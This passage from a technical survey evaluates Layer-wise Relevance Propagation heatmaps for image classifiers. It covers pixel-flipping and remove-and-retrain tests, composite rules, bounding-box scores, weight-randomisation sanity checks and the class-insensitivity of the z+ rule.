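The score may fall because the network has lost evidence, or because a photograph with squares of coloured noise is unlike anything in the training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large the second effect can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 layers, dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

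Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). It removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains new networks from scratch and measures how much accuracy they lose. Gradient maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that compute gradients for many noisy copies of an image did much better. One averages the squared gradients, and the other takes the variance of the gradients. Hooker and colleagues didn't test LRP, and they warn against applying their results to methods they left out.

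The test by Samek and colleagues damaged much less of the image, 15.7% instead of 90%. The random order also put the same noise in the same number of squares, so a general sensitivity to noise cannot explain why LRP beat it. The position of the squares could still matter, since clustered squares may disturb a network differently from scattered ones. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022), which compared heatmap rankings with random masking on VGG-16, concludes that the isolation of the damaged pixels and the loss of the information they held both lower the score.

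Retraining also means that ROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, while a heatmap should explain what the existing network used. Hooker and colleagues illustrate their method with a linear classifier that has 16 inputs. The same random fluctuation disturbs all of them, but only four also carry the signal. They consider ranking the other 12 first the worst possible order, yet removing inputs in that order quickly lowered the original classifier's accuracy. With retraining, the accuracy stayed the same until they started removing the four informative inputs, which they take as a success for ROAR. But a least-squares classifier uses the other 12 inputs to estimate the fluctuation and subtract it, so the original classifier did depend on them.

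ROAR is also biased. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred heatmaps before testing them. Blurring can't add any information about the network, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. The reason seems to be the shape of the removed area. On bird photographs, removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained network with an accuracy of 71%. Removing one random rectangle of the same total area left 28%, because neighbouring pixels can't fill in for a large gap. A random rectangle would therefore score far better on ROAR than scattered random pixels, although neither explains anything about the network.

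In a 2020 pixel-flipping test, Samek and colleagues made the damage less conspicuous by inpainting each gap, which extends the surrounding picture into it. They compared LRP, occlusion and integrated gradients on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Integrated gradients produced by far the steepest initial fall, but then the curve flattened. They connect this pattern with adversarial examples, small changes that fool a network without removing what a person would call evidence, and report that LRP and occlusion didn't have this problem. A steep early fall can therefore be misleading, even with inpainting.

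### The authors of the test and its missing rival

All five researchers who ran the 2015 test had also co-written the paper that introduced LRP. They argue that the test relies only on the assumption that a good heatmap ranks regions by relevance, which doesn't depend on conservation. They used networks that other researchers had trained and didn't tune LRP's parameters for the test. They think LRP was at a slight disadvantage, because a score of zero doesn't mean that these networks are undecided.

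This justifies the measure more than the choice of methods to compare against. Samek and colleagues write that gradient maps address a slightly different problem. Those maps also discard the gradient's sign, so a square with strong evidence against the class can rank near the top, and destroying it may raise the score. The maps' loss in this comparison is therefore weak evidence about how a gradient would do with its sign and the pixel values included.

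The test didn't include gradient × input, the natural comparison for LRP. It did include LRP-ε with ε = 0.01, which nearly equals gradient × input. But Samek and colleagues report that LRP-ε did slightly better than LRP-αβ without distinguishing the two values of ε, so the 2015 results can't separate the effect of the propagation rules from that of multiplying by the pixel values.

*DeepFaith* (2025) ranked explanation methods by ten measures of faithfulness on ImageNet, using DeiT, a vision transformer. Gradient × input had an average rank of 12.3, slightly worse than the plain gradient's 11.0. On VGG-16, Zhang and colleagues gave LRP-0 a faithfulness score of 0.086, close to the 0.070 of integrated gradients, and tuned LRP-αβ a score of 1.46. These scores suggest that LRP-αβ is more faithful than LRP-0, but they should be treated with caution. The measure is supposed to be a correlation,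 which can't exceed 1, and LRP-αβ had been tuned for this measure while the rival methods kept their standard settings.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) makes a more careful comparison, testing methods on 565 photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. Some of its authors work at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and the Technical University of Berlin, where LRP originated, but they also tuned the rival methods, using 50 separate photographs.

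The pixel test replaces pixels with the image's average value in 96 steps and reports the average logit over the first 20. The patch test does the same with squares of 39 × 39 pixels until none are left. Lower numbers are better in both tests. Where a method had several settings, the table shows the one chosen for faithfulness. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by the gradient and enlarges the result into a coarse heatmap.

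| Method | VGG-16, pixels | VGG-16, patches | ResNet-50, pixels | ResNet-50, patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency map | 10.96 | 6.47 | 5.91 | 5.03 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.89 | 6.44 | 5.82 | 4.95 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.24 | 5.77 | 5.19 | 4.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 12.47 | 5.64 | 6.15 | 4.34 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 9.49 | 5.18 | 4.71 | 4.02 |
| LRP-ε, tuned | 8.17 | 5.49 | 4.91 | 4.28 |
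| LRP-γ, tuned | 7.89 | 5.08 | 4.43 | 3.93 |

All three LRP rules beat the plain gradient by a wide margin in every column, so the main result of 2015 has held up on newer networks and with a gentler kind of damage. The lead over improved gradient methods is smaller. On VGG-16, LRP-αβ with the 2015 parameters is level with SmoothGrad in the pixel test, within the margin of error. (The tuned LRP-γ for ResNet-50 combines several rules.)

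The table is also relevant to gradient × input, because integrated gradients similarly multiplies gradients by the difference between each pixel and black. It is barely better than the plain gradient on ResNet-50, and on VGG-16 it is worse in the pixel test. The test puts it at a disadvantage by ranking values by their absolute size, which removes pixels with strong negative values early, although removing them should raise the score. But LRP also has negative values and still does well.

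The search for ε, which covered values from 0.01, where LRP-ε is close to gradient × input, up to 2, offers more direct evidence. On the faithfulness measures, ε = 1 did best for VGG-16 and ε = 2 for ResNet-50. The selection used only 50 photographs, so the exact values are uncertain, but both are far from the gradient × input end of the range. Damping weak and contradictory neurons therefore seems to improve the ranking beyond what multiplying by the input achieves.

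Grad-CAM's results depend strongly on the size of the removed area. Its heatmap is too coarse to rank neighbouring pixels, so it does worse than the plain gradient when single pixel values are removed, but it does clearly better when whole patches are removed. The 9 × 9 squares of the 2015 test lie between these sizes. Any ranking of methods therefore depends on the size of the area removed. Grad-CAM and similar methods also do well on some measures of how much of the heatmap falls on the object.

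On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, LRP-γ again beats the plain gradient in the pixel test, with a score of 6.40 against 8.08. The paper's new method, a modification of LRP-αβ, concentrates more of the heatmap on the object than any other method tested on this model, but it is less faithful than the established LRP rules.

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about LRP with a stricter procedure. It removes only pixels whose importance it can guarantee against small changes to the image, in descending order of importance. On ResNet-18, a smaller residual network, the first step lowered the network's confidence most for LRP and for RISE, a method that covers random parts of the image many times and records the output. Grad-CAM caused the smallest drop. When the test used heatmaps of the final layer instead of the pixels, most methods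 changed the prediction in the first step, even some that located the object poorly. The paper suggests that damage from the grid pattern of those maps may disrupt the network by itself.

Most of these benchmarks lack a control stronger than chance. An edge filter doesn't use the network, but it finds the outlines of objects, and damaging those may well lower the score. Hooker and colleagues included such a filter. *Feature salience* (2026) used one as a baseline for deconvolution, integrated gradients, LRP-ε, LRP-αβ and one other method, on images with and without watermarks and with altered brightness. It concludes that the explanations follow what stands out in an image more than what is informative for the task. Samek and colleagues used only random order as a control in 2015, so their test doesn't show how much of LRP's lead an edge filter would have matched.

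## A dog and a cat in one photograph, and rules chosen layer by layer

The 2015 test on 5,040 ImageNet images explained only the class the network predicted, so it didn't show whether a heatmap would look different for another class. One way to check is to explain both classes in a photograph of two animals. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) gave VGG-16 a picture of a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat, then ran LRP once from the logit of each class. If a heatmap shows the evidence for a class, the two heatmaps should differ.

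With LRP-0 in every layer, the heatmaps for the dog and the cat are both finely speckled, and the speckle is strongest in the same places. This is noise from shattered gradients, which also affects gradient × input. With the z+ rule in every layer, the speckle disappears and each heatmap looks good, but the two look much the same. This failure is easier to miss, because someone who sees only one heatmap has no reason to distrust it.

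Composite LRP, which uses different rules in different parts of the network, separates the animals. Its heatmap for "tiger cat" has positive relevance on the cat and negative relevance on features that contradict the class, such as those of the dog. VGG-16 learned to treat dog features as evidence against "tiger cat" even though each training photograph had only one label. Kohlbrenner and colleagues repeated the comparison with other pairs, including a zebra and an African elephant whose logits were almost equal, at 16.87 and 16.28.

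### From the class score down to the pixels

The usual composite applies LRP-0, or LRP-ε with a very small ε, to the fully connected layers near the output. The convolutional layers get LRP-γ, or LRP-αβ with α = 1 or α = 2, and the first layer gets a rule made for pixels.

The fully connected layers need a rule that keeps evidence against the class. Suppose an output layer has three input features from the photograph: fur with an activation of 4, stripes with 3 and a dog's markings with 5. The cat's logit is fur + 2 × stripes − markings = 5, and the dog's is fur − stripes + 2 × markings = 11.

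| Feature | Cat, LRP-0 | Cat, z+ rule | Dog, LRP-0 | Dog, z+ rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.1 |
| Stripes | 6 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Markings | −5 | 0 | 10 | 7.9 |
| Sum | 5 | 5 | 11 | 11 |

Under the z+ rule, the dog's markings can never count as evidence against the cat. The explanations for the two classes still differ after one layer, but applying the rule throughout the network tends to trace the same chains of active neurons for every class.

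The z+ rule has another problem at the output, because a logit can be negative. If two neurons contribute 2 and −5 to a class, its logit is −3. LRP-0 assigns them relevances of 2 and −5. The z+ rule assigns the entire −3 to the neuron that supported the class, so all the colours in the heatmap show the wrong sign.

In the convolutional layers, the noise of LRP-0 is the bigger problem, so the composite uses LRP-αβ there. With β = 0, this is the z+ rule, which multiplies relevance by fractions that are never negative, so the −5 for the dog's markings stays negative through every convolutional layer. The composite can therefore still colour the dog blue.

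The first layer takes pixels as input, and a pixel value of zero is a colour like any other. For example, a neuron that detects edges might have a weight of 1 on one pixel and −1 on its neighbour. If the pixels have brightness 0.9 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the activation is 0.7. If the neuron's relevance is also 0.7, LRP-0 gives the pixels relevances of 0.9 and −0.2. But the neuron responds to the contrast between the pixels, and the dark pixel is as much a part of the edge as the bright one.

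The flat rule ignores both weights and pixel values. For a neuron with $n_j$ inputs,

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{1}{n_j}\, R_j,$$

so each pixel gets 0.35. The bounded-input rule is the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule from the Taylor derivation. With $l_i$ and $h_i$ as the lowest and highest values a pixel can have, its formula can be rearranged into

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{(x_i - l_i)\,w_{ij}^+ + (h_i - x_i)\,|w_{ij}^-|}{\sum_{i'} \left[(x_{i'} - l_{i'})\,w_{i'j}^+ + (h_{i'} - x_{i'})\,|w_{i'j}^-|\right]}\, R_j.$$

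In this form it's clear that no term can be negative. The bright pixel has a term of 0.9 and the dark one a term of 0.8, so they receive 0.37 and 0.33.

### The castle and its traffic sign

Montavon uses a composite with four parts for the castle photograph:

| Part of VGG-16 | Rule |
|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers | LRP-0 |
| Upper six convolutional layers | LRP-ε, with ε a quarter of the typical size of the sums |
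| Next six convolutional layers | LRP-γ, with γ = 0.25 |
| First convolutional layer | Bounded-input rule |

After the usual subtraction and rescaling of colours, red values in the bottom row can range from about −2.12 to 2.25. The ranges for green and blue are slightly different.

The finished heatmap is red along the outline of the castle. A traffic sign and a roof on the left are blue. ImageNet has classes for both kinds of object, and VGG-16 gives "street sign" a logit of 7.1 and "thatched roof" 7.0, so it may well have learned to treat such objects as evidence against "castle". Montavon also plots the relevance at several layers from the output back to the input, and the picture gets finer with each one.

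### From the fur to the whole cat

Using the flat rule in more layers stops that refinement. Kohlbrenner and colleagues show heatmaps for the dog and cat with the flat rule in no layers, in the lowest three convolutional layers, and in every convolutional and pooling layer. The first heatmap of the cat picks out the fur pattern, while the last is a soft patch over the cat's location.

The size of the windows explains the change. In VGG-16, a neuron in the third convolutional layer depends on 10 × 10 pixels, and the flat rule spreads its relevance over that area, with more near the centre. A neuron after the last pooling layer depends on 212 × 212 pixels, almost the whole image. That layer has only 7 × 7 positions, so using the flat rule from there down to the pixels amounts to enlarging and blurring a 7 × 7 heatmap. Kohlbrenner and colleagues compare the result to class activation mapping,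 a method that enlarges the last feature maps directly, although their version also distributes negative relevance. The animals can be told apart even in this coarse heatmap, which fits the idea that the fully connected layers separate them.

The flat rule comes from bag-of-words classifiers, where the link between a patch's statistics and its individual pixels is lost, so LRP had to spread relevance evenly over each patch. In *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016) made this even spreading an option for neural networks too. The user chooses a layer, and below it the rule distributes relevance using only the positions of the windows. Bach and colleagues recommend a fine heatmap for finding the local cues a classifier uses and a coarse one for finding the image regions it relies on. For tissue samples, they suggest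 locating a suspicious area with the coarse heatmap and checking the decision with the fine one. The rule is useless in fully connected layers, where every neuron is connected to every input and the heatmap would be uniform.

### Counting relevance inside the bounding box

Until 2019, the case for composites rested on how the heatmaps looked. Kohlbrenner and colleagues put numbers to it with the bounding boxes that people had drawn around objects. They measured the share of positive relevance that falls inside the box, and a second score that adjusts for the size of the box:

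$$\mu = \frac{R_{\mathrm{in}}}{R_{\mathrm{tot}}}, \qquad \mu_w = \mu \cdot \frac{S_{\mathrm{tot}}}{S_{\mathrm{in}}}.$$

$R_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $R_{\mathrm{tot}}$ are the positive relevance in the box and in the whole image, and $S_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $S_{\mathrm{tot}}$ are the areas of the box and the image in pixels. If a box covers a fifth of the image and contains 60% of the positive relevance, $\mu$ is 0.6 and $\mu_w$ is 3. A uniform heatmap always has a $\mu_w$ of 1. The weighting matters because a box that fills most of the image contains most of the relevance from any method.

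They ran the test with VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and with a CaffeNet model on about 10,000 images from PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 20 classes and often shows several in one photograph. Every heatmap explained the correct label, even when the network had predicted a different one. Guided backpropagation, one of the rival methods, computes a gradient but drops negative signals at each ReLU as it passes backward through the network.

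| Method | ImageNet, weighted | ImageNet, share | VOC, weighted | VOC, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat first layer | 1.902 | 0.714 | 2.716 | 0.532 |
| Composite, α = 2 | 1.797 | 0.693 | 2.475 | 0.504 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 1.704 | 0.690 | 2.664 | 0.539 |
| Composite, α = 1, flat first layer | 1.704 | 0.690 | 2.598 | 0.535 |
| LRP-αβ everywhere, α = 2 | 1.702 | 0.706 | 1.843 | 0.452 |
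| Guided backpropagation | 1.640 | 0.710 | 1.943 | 0.470 |
| LRP-αβ everywhere, α = 1 | 1.609 | 0.699 | 1.486 | 0.403 |
| LRP-0 everywhere | 1.347 | 0.632 | 2.128 | 0.480 |
| Uniform heatmap | 1.000 | 0.547 | 1.000 | 0.322 |

One label here corrects the original table, where two ImageNet rows, with weighted scores of 1.797 and 1.702, are both labeled as LRP-αβ everywhere with α = 2. The row with 1.797 is almost certainly the composite with α = 2 and no flat rule, which is listed in the VOC half but missing from the ImageNet half. Its unweighted share of 0.693 is also close to those of the other composites, while the other row's 0.706 is closer to those of the uniform rules.

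The correction affects Kohlbrenner and colleagues' conclusion that the composite strategy matters more than fine-tuning the parameters. On ImageNet, the two matter about equally. Moving from a uniform rule to a composite adds about 0.095 to the weighted score, and moving from α = 1 to α = 2 adds 0.093. The conclusion holds on VOC, where the composite adds 1.18 with α = 1 and 0.63 with α = 2.

The dog-and-cat photograph helps explain why the results differ between ImageNet and VOC. An ImageNet photograph has one label and usually one main object, so highlighting every object does little harm. In a VOC photograph with several objects, it puts relevance on the wrong ones. LRP-αβ with α = 1 in every layer drops nearly to the bottom on VOC, just above the uniform heatmap.

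LRP-0 does the reverse, coming last among the methods on ImageNet but beating guided backpropagation on VOC. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute this to network depth, since by their count CaffeNet has 13 layers and VGG-16 has 21. The two tests also use different photographs and training data, so depth may not be the whole reason. LRP-0 stands in for gradient × input, so these tests include a comparison that the 2015 region test lacked, but this time they leave out the plain gradient saliency map.

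### Should the relevance stay on the object?

The test rewards heatmaps that stay on the object, which is only appropriate if the network also relies only on the object. LRP's inventors had warned against assuming this in 2015, with the blank paper beside a 3 as one example. In the 2016 paper on resolution, Bach and colleagues found a network using a chandelier as evidence for "chair" in images of living rooms. Another classifier reacted strongly to black pebbles in the snow beside a dog, apparently because they resembled eyes. A faithful heatmap of either decision has relevance outside the box, which lowers its score on the test.

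Kohlbrenner and colleagues concede that both collections contain such biases, and they checked how much the networks depend on the object. They painted over either the inside or the outside of each box with the average colour and recorded the change in the correct class's logit. Painting over the object lowered the logit more, most clearly for small objects, even though the painted background was then much larger. So on average these networks rely mainly on the object, but classes like "chair" may be exceptions, and the check doesn't show how much relevance should lie outside the box.

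Sarpong and Commey list box scores among the measures that mix up faithfulness with plausibility, meaning agreement with what a person would mark. Most objects in ImageNet are near the middle of the picture, so a round blob in the centre of every image, drawn without looking at the network, would score higher than the uniform heatmap.

*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2022) gives better evidence that composites follow the network. Using 50 ImageNet classes, it compares the z+ rule applied everywhere with a composite that uses LRP-ε in the fully connected layers and z+ in the convolutions. On VGG-16, the similarity between the heatmap for the correct class and the heatmap for a random other class was 1.00 with the uniform rule and 0.54 with the composite. The composite is therefore far more sensitive to the class, and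 the dog and cat result was not unique to that photograph. The composite was only slightly more faithful when the researchers blurred the highest-ranked regions and measured the AOPC, which was 0.39 for the composite and 0.36 for the uniform rule.

### Batch normalisation and skip connections

Both VGG-16 and CaffeNet lack two parts that later networks use. One is batch normalisation. Folding it into the neighbouring layer keeps the heatmap from depending on whether the rescaling is a separate step. If the layer has weights $w$ and bias $b$, and the normalisation subtracts $m$, multiplies by $s$ and adds $c$, the merged layer has

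$$w_{\mathrm{new}} = s\,w, \qquad b_{\mathrm{new}} = s\,(b - m) + c.$$

Pahde and colleagues measured the effect of folding on four kinds of network. DenseNet-121, which places the normalisation before a ReLU instead of straight after a convolution, gained the most. Its AOPC rose from 0.26 to 0.33 with the composite just described. But on EfficientNet-B0, with α = 2 and β = 1, folding lowered the AOPC from 0.29 to 0.20.

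The other is the skip connection, the route by which a residual network carries a block's input past the block. LRP has to divide relevance between the two routes at the point where they meet. The relevance of the block's input is then the sum of what comes back along both, as *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* describes. Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, considered an equal split and a split by absolute size. With $h_s$ for the value from the skip connection and $h_m$ for the value from the block, the second gives the skip connection

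$$R_s = \frac{|h_s|}{|h_s| + |h_m|}\, R.$$

Suppose the skip connection delivers 3, the block delivers −1, and their sum of 2 has a relevance of 2. LRP-0 assigns 3 to the skip connection and −1 to the block, an equal split assigns 1 and 1, and the split by size assigns 1.5 and 0.5. All three conserve relevance. But the split by size gives the block positive relevance even though the block lowered the sum. Dividing by absolute size had a similar effect in the linear example, where it turned trees into evidence for a city.

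Otsuki and colleagues chose the split by size after preliminary experiments and used the z+ rule in the other layers. On ResNet-50, this combination beat the other methods they tested, including integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, on a score measured by adding and removing pixels in order of relevance. Their raw heatmaps concentrated too much on irrelevant spots, so they rounded the values to eight levels. After rounding, the values no longer add up exactly to the network's output score.

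### Choosing the rules and reporting them

A composite leaves many constants to set. Pahde and colleagues tried to map the choices for LRP-γ on VGG-13, a slightly smaller relative of VGG-16. They divided its layers into four groups and tried six values of γ from 0 to 10 in each, with and without folding, which makes 2 × 6⁴ = 2,592 configurations. The γ in the lowest layers most affected whether a heatmap stays stable under small changes to the image, while the γ in the fully connected layers most affected whether it changes with the class. Composites assume this difference between lower and upper layers. A high γ near the pixels helped on every measure of noise, faithfulness and location, but the best overall configuration was different for each measure.

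In 2025, Zhang and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to choose a rule for each layer. On the whole, the resulting composites did no better than a single rule with constants tuned for each layer. They attribute this to the size of the search space and the computation needed to explore it. They also measured faithfulness, sparseness and stability but not sensitivity to the class, where composites improve most. To get separate heatmaps for a French loaf and a wine bottle in one photograph, they had to subtract a heatmap for all classes together.

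*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) objects that the constants depend on the set of images and that a human expert must adjust them. The searches partly support this objection. Zhang and colleagues tuned their constants on 64 ImageNet photographs for a single network, and the same values may not suit another.

Most users start from a ready-made composite instead. Zennit, a package for the PyTorch software library, has one called EpsilonPlusFlat, which uses LRP-ε in the fully connected layers, z+ in the convolutions and the flat rule at the first layer. EpsilonGammaBox keeps LRP-ε in the fully connected layers but uses LRP-γ in the convolutions and the bounded-input rule at the first layer. Zennit's tutorial *Image Classification with VGG and ResNet* also covers tools that merge batch normalisation into neighbouring layers and handle skip connections, and a way to assign a rule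 to each layer by name. Its example code loads networks with random weights by default, so the printed predictions for a photograph of a lighthouse are all wrong. Anyone copying the code has to load the trained weights first, or the heatmaps will explain an untrained network.

The name "composite LRP" can therefore refer to quite different calculations. In 2026 Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for papers that use heatmaps. Under this checklist, papers should report the exact output explained, such as the logit or the probability, and any clipping, smoothing or rescaling before display. They should also test whether the heatmap depends on the trained weights, and include at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. None of the items is specifically about propagation rules, although Sarpong and Commey write in the survey's conclusion that papers should state them.

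Specifying LRP fully means stating the rule and constant for every layer, and how biases, pooling, batch normalisation and skip connections are treated. For LRP-αβ, it also means stating what happens at neurons whose contributions all have the same sign. Gibaru and Nyiri note that papers on the rule usually omit this.

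## Whether the heatmap changes when the class changes

Sixt and colleagues show an image for which the z+ rule, applied to VGG-16, produces heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" that look identical. They scaled both heatmaps to the range from 0 to 1 and measured the size of the difference between them. Its L1 norm was 0.000371.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues had the same problem with a photograph of a dog and a cat, and solved it on VGG-16 with composite LRP. Sixt and colleagues looked for the cause, and their explanation also suggests where composite LRP will fail.

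### Randomising the weights

A heatmap that explains what a network has learned should change when someone destroys what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) test this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the weights of the output layer with random numbers, then those of the layer below, and so on down to the first layer. After each step, they compare the new heatmap with the original. A variant randomises one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the others. In a separate test, they train a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compare its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

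One of their measures is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. Another is the rank correlation between the pixel values of the two heatmaps.

Gradient saliency maps and Grad-CAM changed as the weights became random, so they passed. Guided backpropagation failed, because its maps stayed the same throughout. (Sixt and colleagues later found a bug that had kept these maps identical even after the early layers became random.)

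The result for gradient × input was mixed, and it applies to LRP-0 wherever the two are equal. In the heatmap for a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights, but the signs were scrambled. The rank correlation with the original heatmap fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers became random, unless Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs. The shape survives because the method multiplies by the pixel values. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) also found that this multiplication carries the image's structure into the heatmap whatever the weights are.

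Adebayo and colleagues didn't test the other LRP rules. Sixt and colleagues did, using 200 ImageNet validation images with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and a small six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. They ran three tests:

1. Compare the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a random class.
2. Randomise the weights from the last layer to the first, as Adebayo and colleagues did.
3. Replace the relevance at a high layer with random numbers and propagate them down. Repeat this with different random numbers and compare the two results.

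The third test uses cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers are proportional. It used five random starts per image, for a total of 1,000 paths through each network. Unrelated starting values should lead to different heatmaps. If they don't, the rule has lost whatever the upper layers contributed.

In the random-class test, one group of methods had an SSIM between 0.4 and 0.8, and the other, which included the z+ rule, had one very close to 1. Randomising the weights produced the same two groups. A random last layer sometimes reversed all the colours under the z+ rule, so Sixt and colleagues also compared the original heatmap with the inverted one and kept the higher similarity.

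### How the class gets lost

For a given image, LRP moves relevance down one layer by multiplying it by a matrix. Each column belongs to one neuron in the upper layer and lists the fractions of that neuron's relevance that go to the neurons below. Choosing a different class changes the starting relevance values at the output layer but not the matrices.

Under the z+ rule, none of the fractions is negative. Take a network in which every layer has two neurons and the same matrix,

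$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each column adds up to one because every neuron hands down all its relevance. Suppose the explanation of one class starts from (1, 0) and that of another from (0, 1):

| Layers passed | First class | Second class | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
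| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) | 0.008 |

Each layer multiplies the gap by 0.3, and both results approach (0.57, 0.43). After ten layers the gap is about 0.000006. In the random-walk picture of Gibaru and Nyiri, where the walk is likely to end up then barely depends on where it started.

The two results in each row are also the columns of the matrix for all those layers together. As the columns become proportional to each other, this matrix approaches rank one, which means it can be written as a column $c$ times a row $\gamma^T$. Multiplying it by any starting list $v$ gives

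$$C v = c\,(\gamma^T v).$$

The term in brackets is a single number, so the class affects only the strength and sign of the heatmap. The usual scaling for display then removes the differences in strength.

Sixt and colleagues proved that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-one matrix, in which all columns are multiples of one another, if the matrices themselves approach a limit that meets two conditions. No column of that limit may be zero, and no two columns may be orthogonal. Non-negative columns are orthogonal when the two neurons they represent send their relevance to entirely different inputs.

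In the proof, the columns are vectors with no negative coordinates. Each further matrix replaces these vectors with non-negative combinations of them. A combination lies between the vectors it combines, so the largest angle between any two of them can't grow, and it shrinks to zero in every case but the two exceptions.

A real network has a limited number of layers, so it matters how quickly the chain of matrices converges. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16. The non-negative chains converged to a single direction, up to rounding error, after seven multiplications. This overstates the speed for a real VGG-16, because the simulation reduced each 3 × 3 filter to a single position. In a real convolutional layer, relevance moves only within small windows, so relevance from distant parts of the image takes many layers to mix, while a fully connected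 layer mixes it all in one step.

The theorem doesn't apply to LRP-0 because its fractions can be negative. If the rows of the matrix are (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), the columns still add up to one, but the gap between the two classes doubles with every layer. Small, meaningless differences can grow too.

### The rules that fail and the rules that pass

| Rule | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
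| z+ rule | Fails | Fails |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | Fails | Fails |
| LRP-αβ, α = 5, β = 4 | Converges less, noisy | Converges considerably |
| Composite, α = 1 or 2 | Changes, but only coarsely | Fails |
| LRP-0 | Passes | Passes |

The theorem doesn't cover the rule with α = 2 and β = 1, which has negative fractions, but the rule still failed when measured, with cosine similarity rising to at least 0.99. Raising α to 5 weakened the effect on VGG-16 and made the heatmaps noisier. Depth doesn't fully explain the effect, since the median similarity under the z+ rule was above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network.

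Because the composites use LRP-0 in the fully connected layers, convergence on VGG-16 starts only at the convolutional layers. The upper layers can still make one region of the heatmap stronger and another weaker, but they can't change which details stand out within a region. This is enough to separate a dog from a cat beside it, which fits the improvement that Kohlbrenner et al. and Pahde et al. found. But if two classes depend on different details of the same animal, their heatmaps may still look alike.

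ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer, so LRP-0 can do little to keep the heatmap specific to the class. Below that layer, average pooling sends the same signal to all 7 × 7 positions of the last convolutional layer. On such a small grid, a few 3 × 3 filters are enough to mix the whole image. The composite therefore didn't prevent the convergence in ResNet-50.

A comparison with DeepLIFT supports this account. DeepLIFT, a related method that propagates differences from a reference image, also treats positive and negative contributions separately, yet it passed the test. Its rule lets relevance change sign between layers wherever the weights are negative. When Sixt and colleagues removed these sign changes, DeepLIFT converged as well.

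Sixt and colleagues also suggest that few people had noticed because it's easy to blame the network for a strange heatmap, and because most ImageNet photographs contain objects of only one class. The loss may not matter much for some purposes. They mention brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, where local, low-level features may be enough to predict the disease.

### Subtracting the other classes

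Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) reported the problem two years earlier in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*. They used the z+ rule in all but the first layer of AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. For each photograph, they made a heatmap for each of the three highest-ranked classes and a fourth for ten classes together, drawn at random from the top hundred. The four heatmaps were nearly identical.

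One explanation for why some LRP heatmaps don't change with the class is that the ReLUs and max-pooling layers determine which neurons can receive relevance, and those neurons are the same for every class. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation. LRP-0 is a counterexample because its relevance passes through the same layers, yet its heatmaps change with the class.

The remedy that Gu and colleagues proposed doesn't depend on their explanation. Contrastive LRP computes a second heatmap for everything that isn't the class and subtracts it:

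$$R_{\mathrm{contrastive}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\mathrm{other}}).$$

One version starts the second heatmap by spreading the class's score evenly over all the other classes. Another reverses the signs of the weights into the class's output neuron. In the matrix example, subtracting the second class's relevance from the first's after four layers gives (0.008, −0.008), and dropping the negative value leaves (0.008, 0). The result correctly picks out the input that favours the first class, but it relies on less than 1% of the relevance. Sixt and colleagues object that the convergence still occurs.

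In photographs of zebras and elephants, ordinary LRP marked both animals whichever class Gu and colleagues chose to explain, but both contrastive versions marked only the animal of the chosen class.

They also covered a 9 × 9 patch around the highest point of each heatmap with average colours and recorded how far the output for the correct class fell. The averages are for the ImageNet validation images, and a larger drop is better:

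| Centre of the patch | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Gradient saliency map | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| LRP, z+ rule | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
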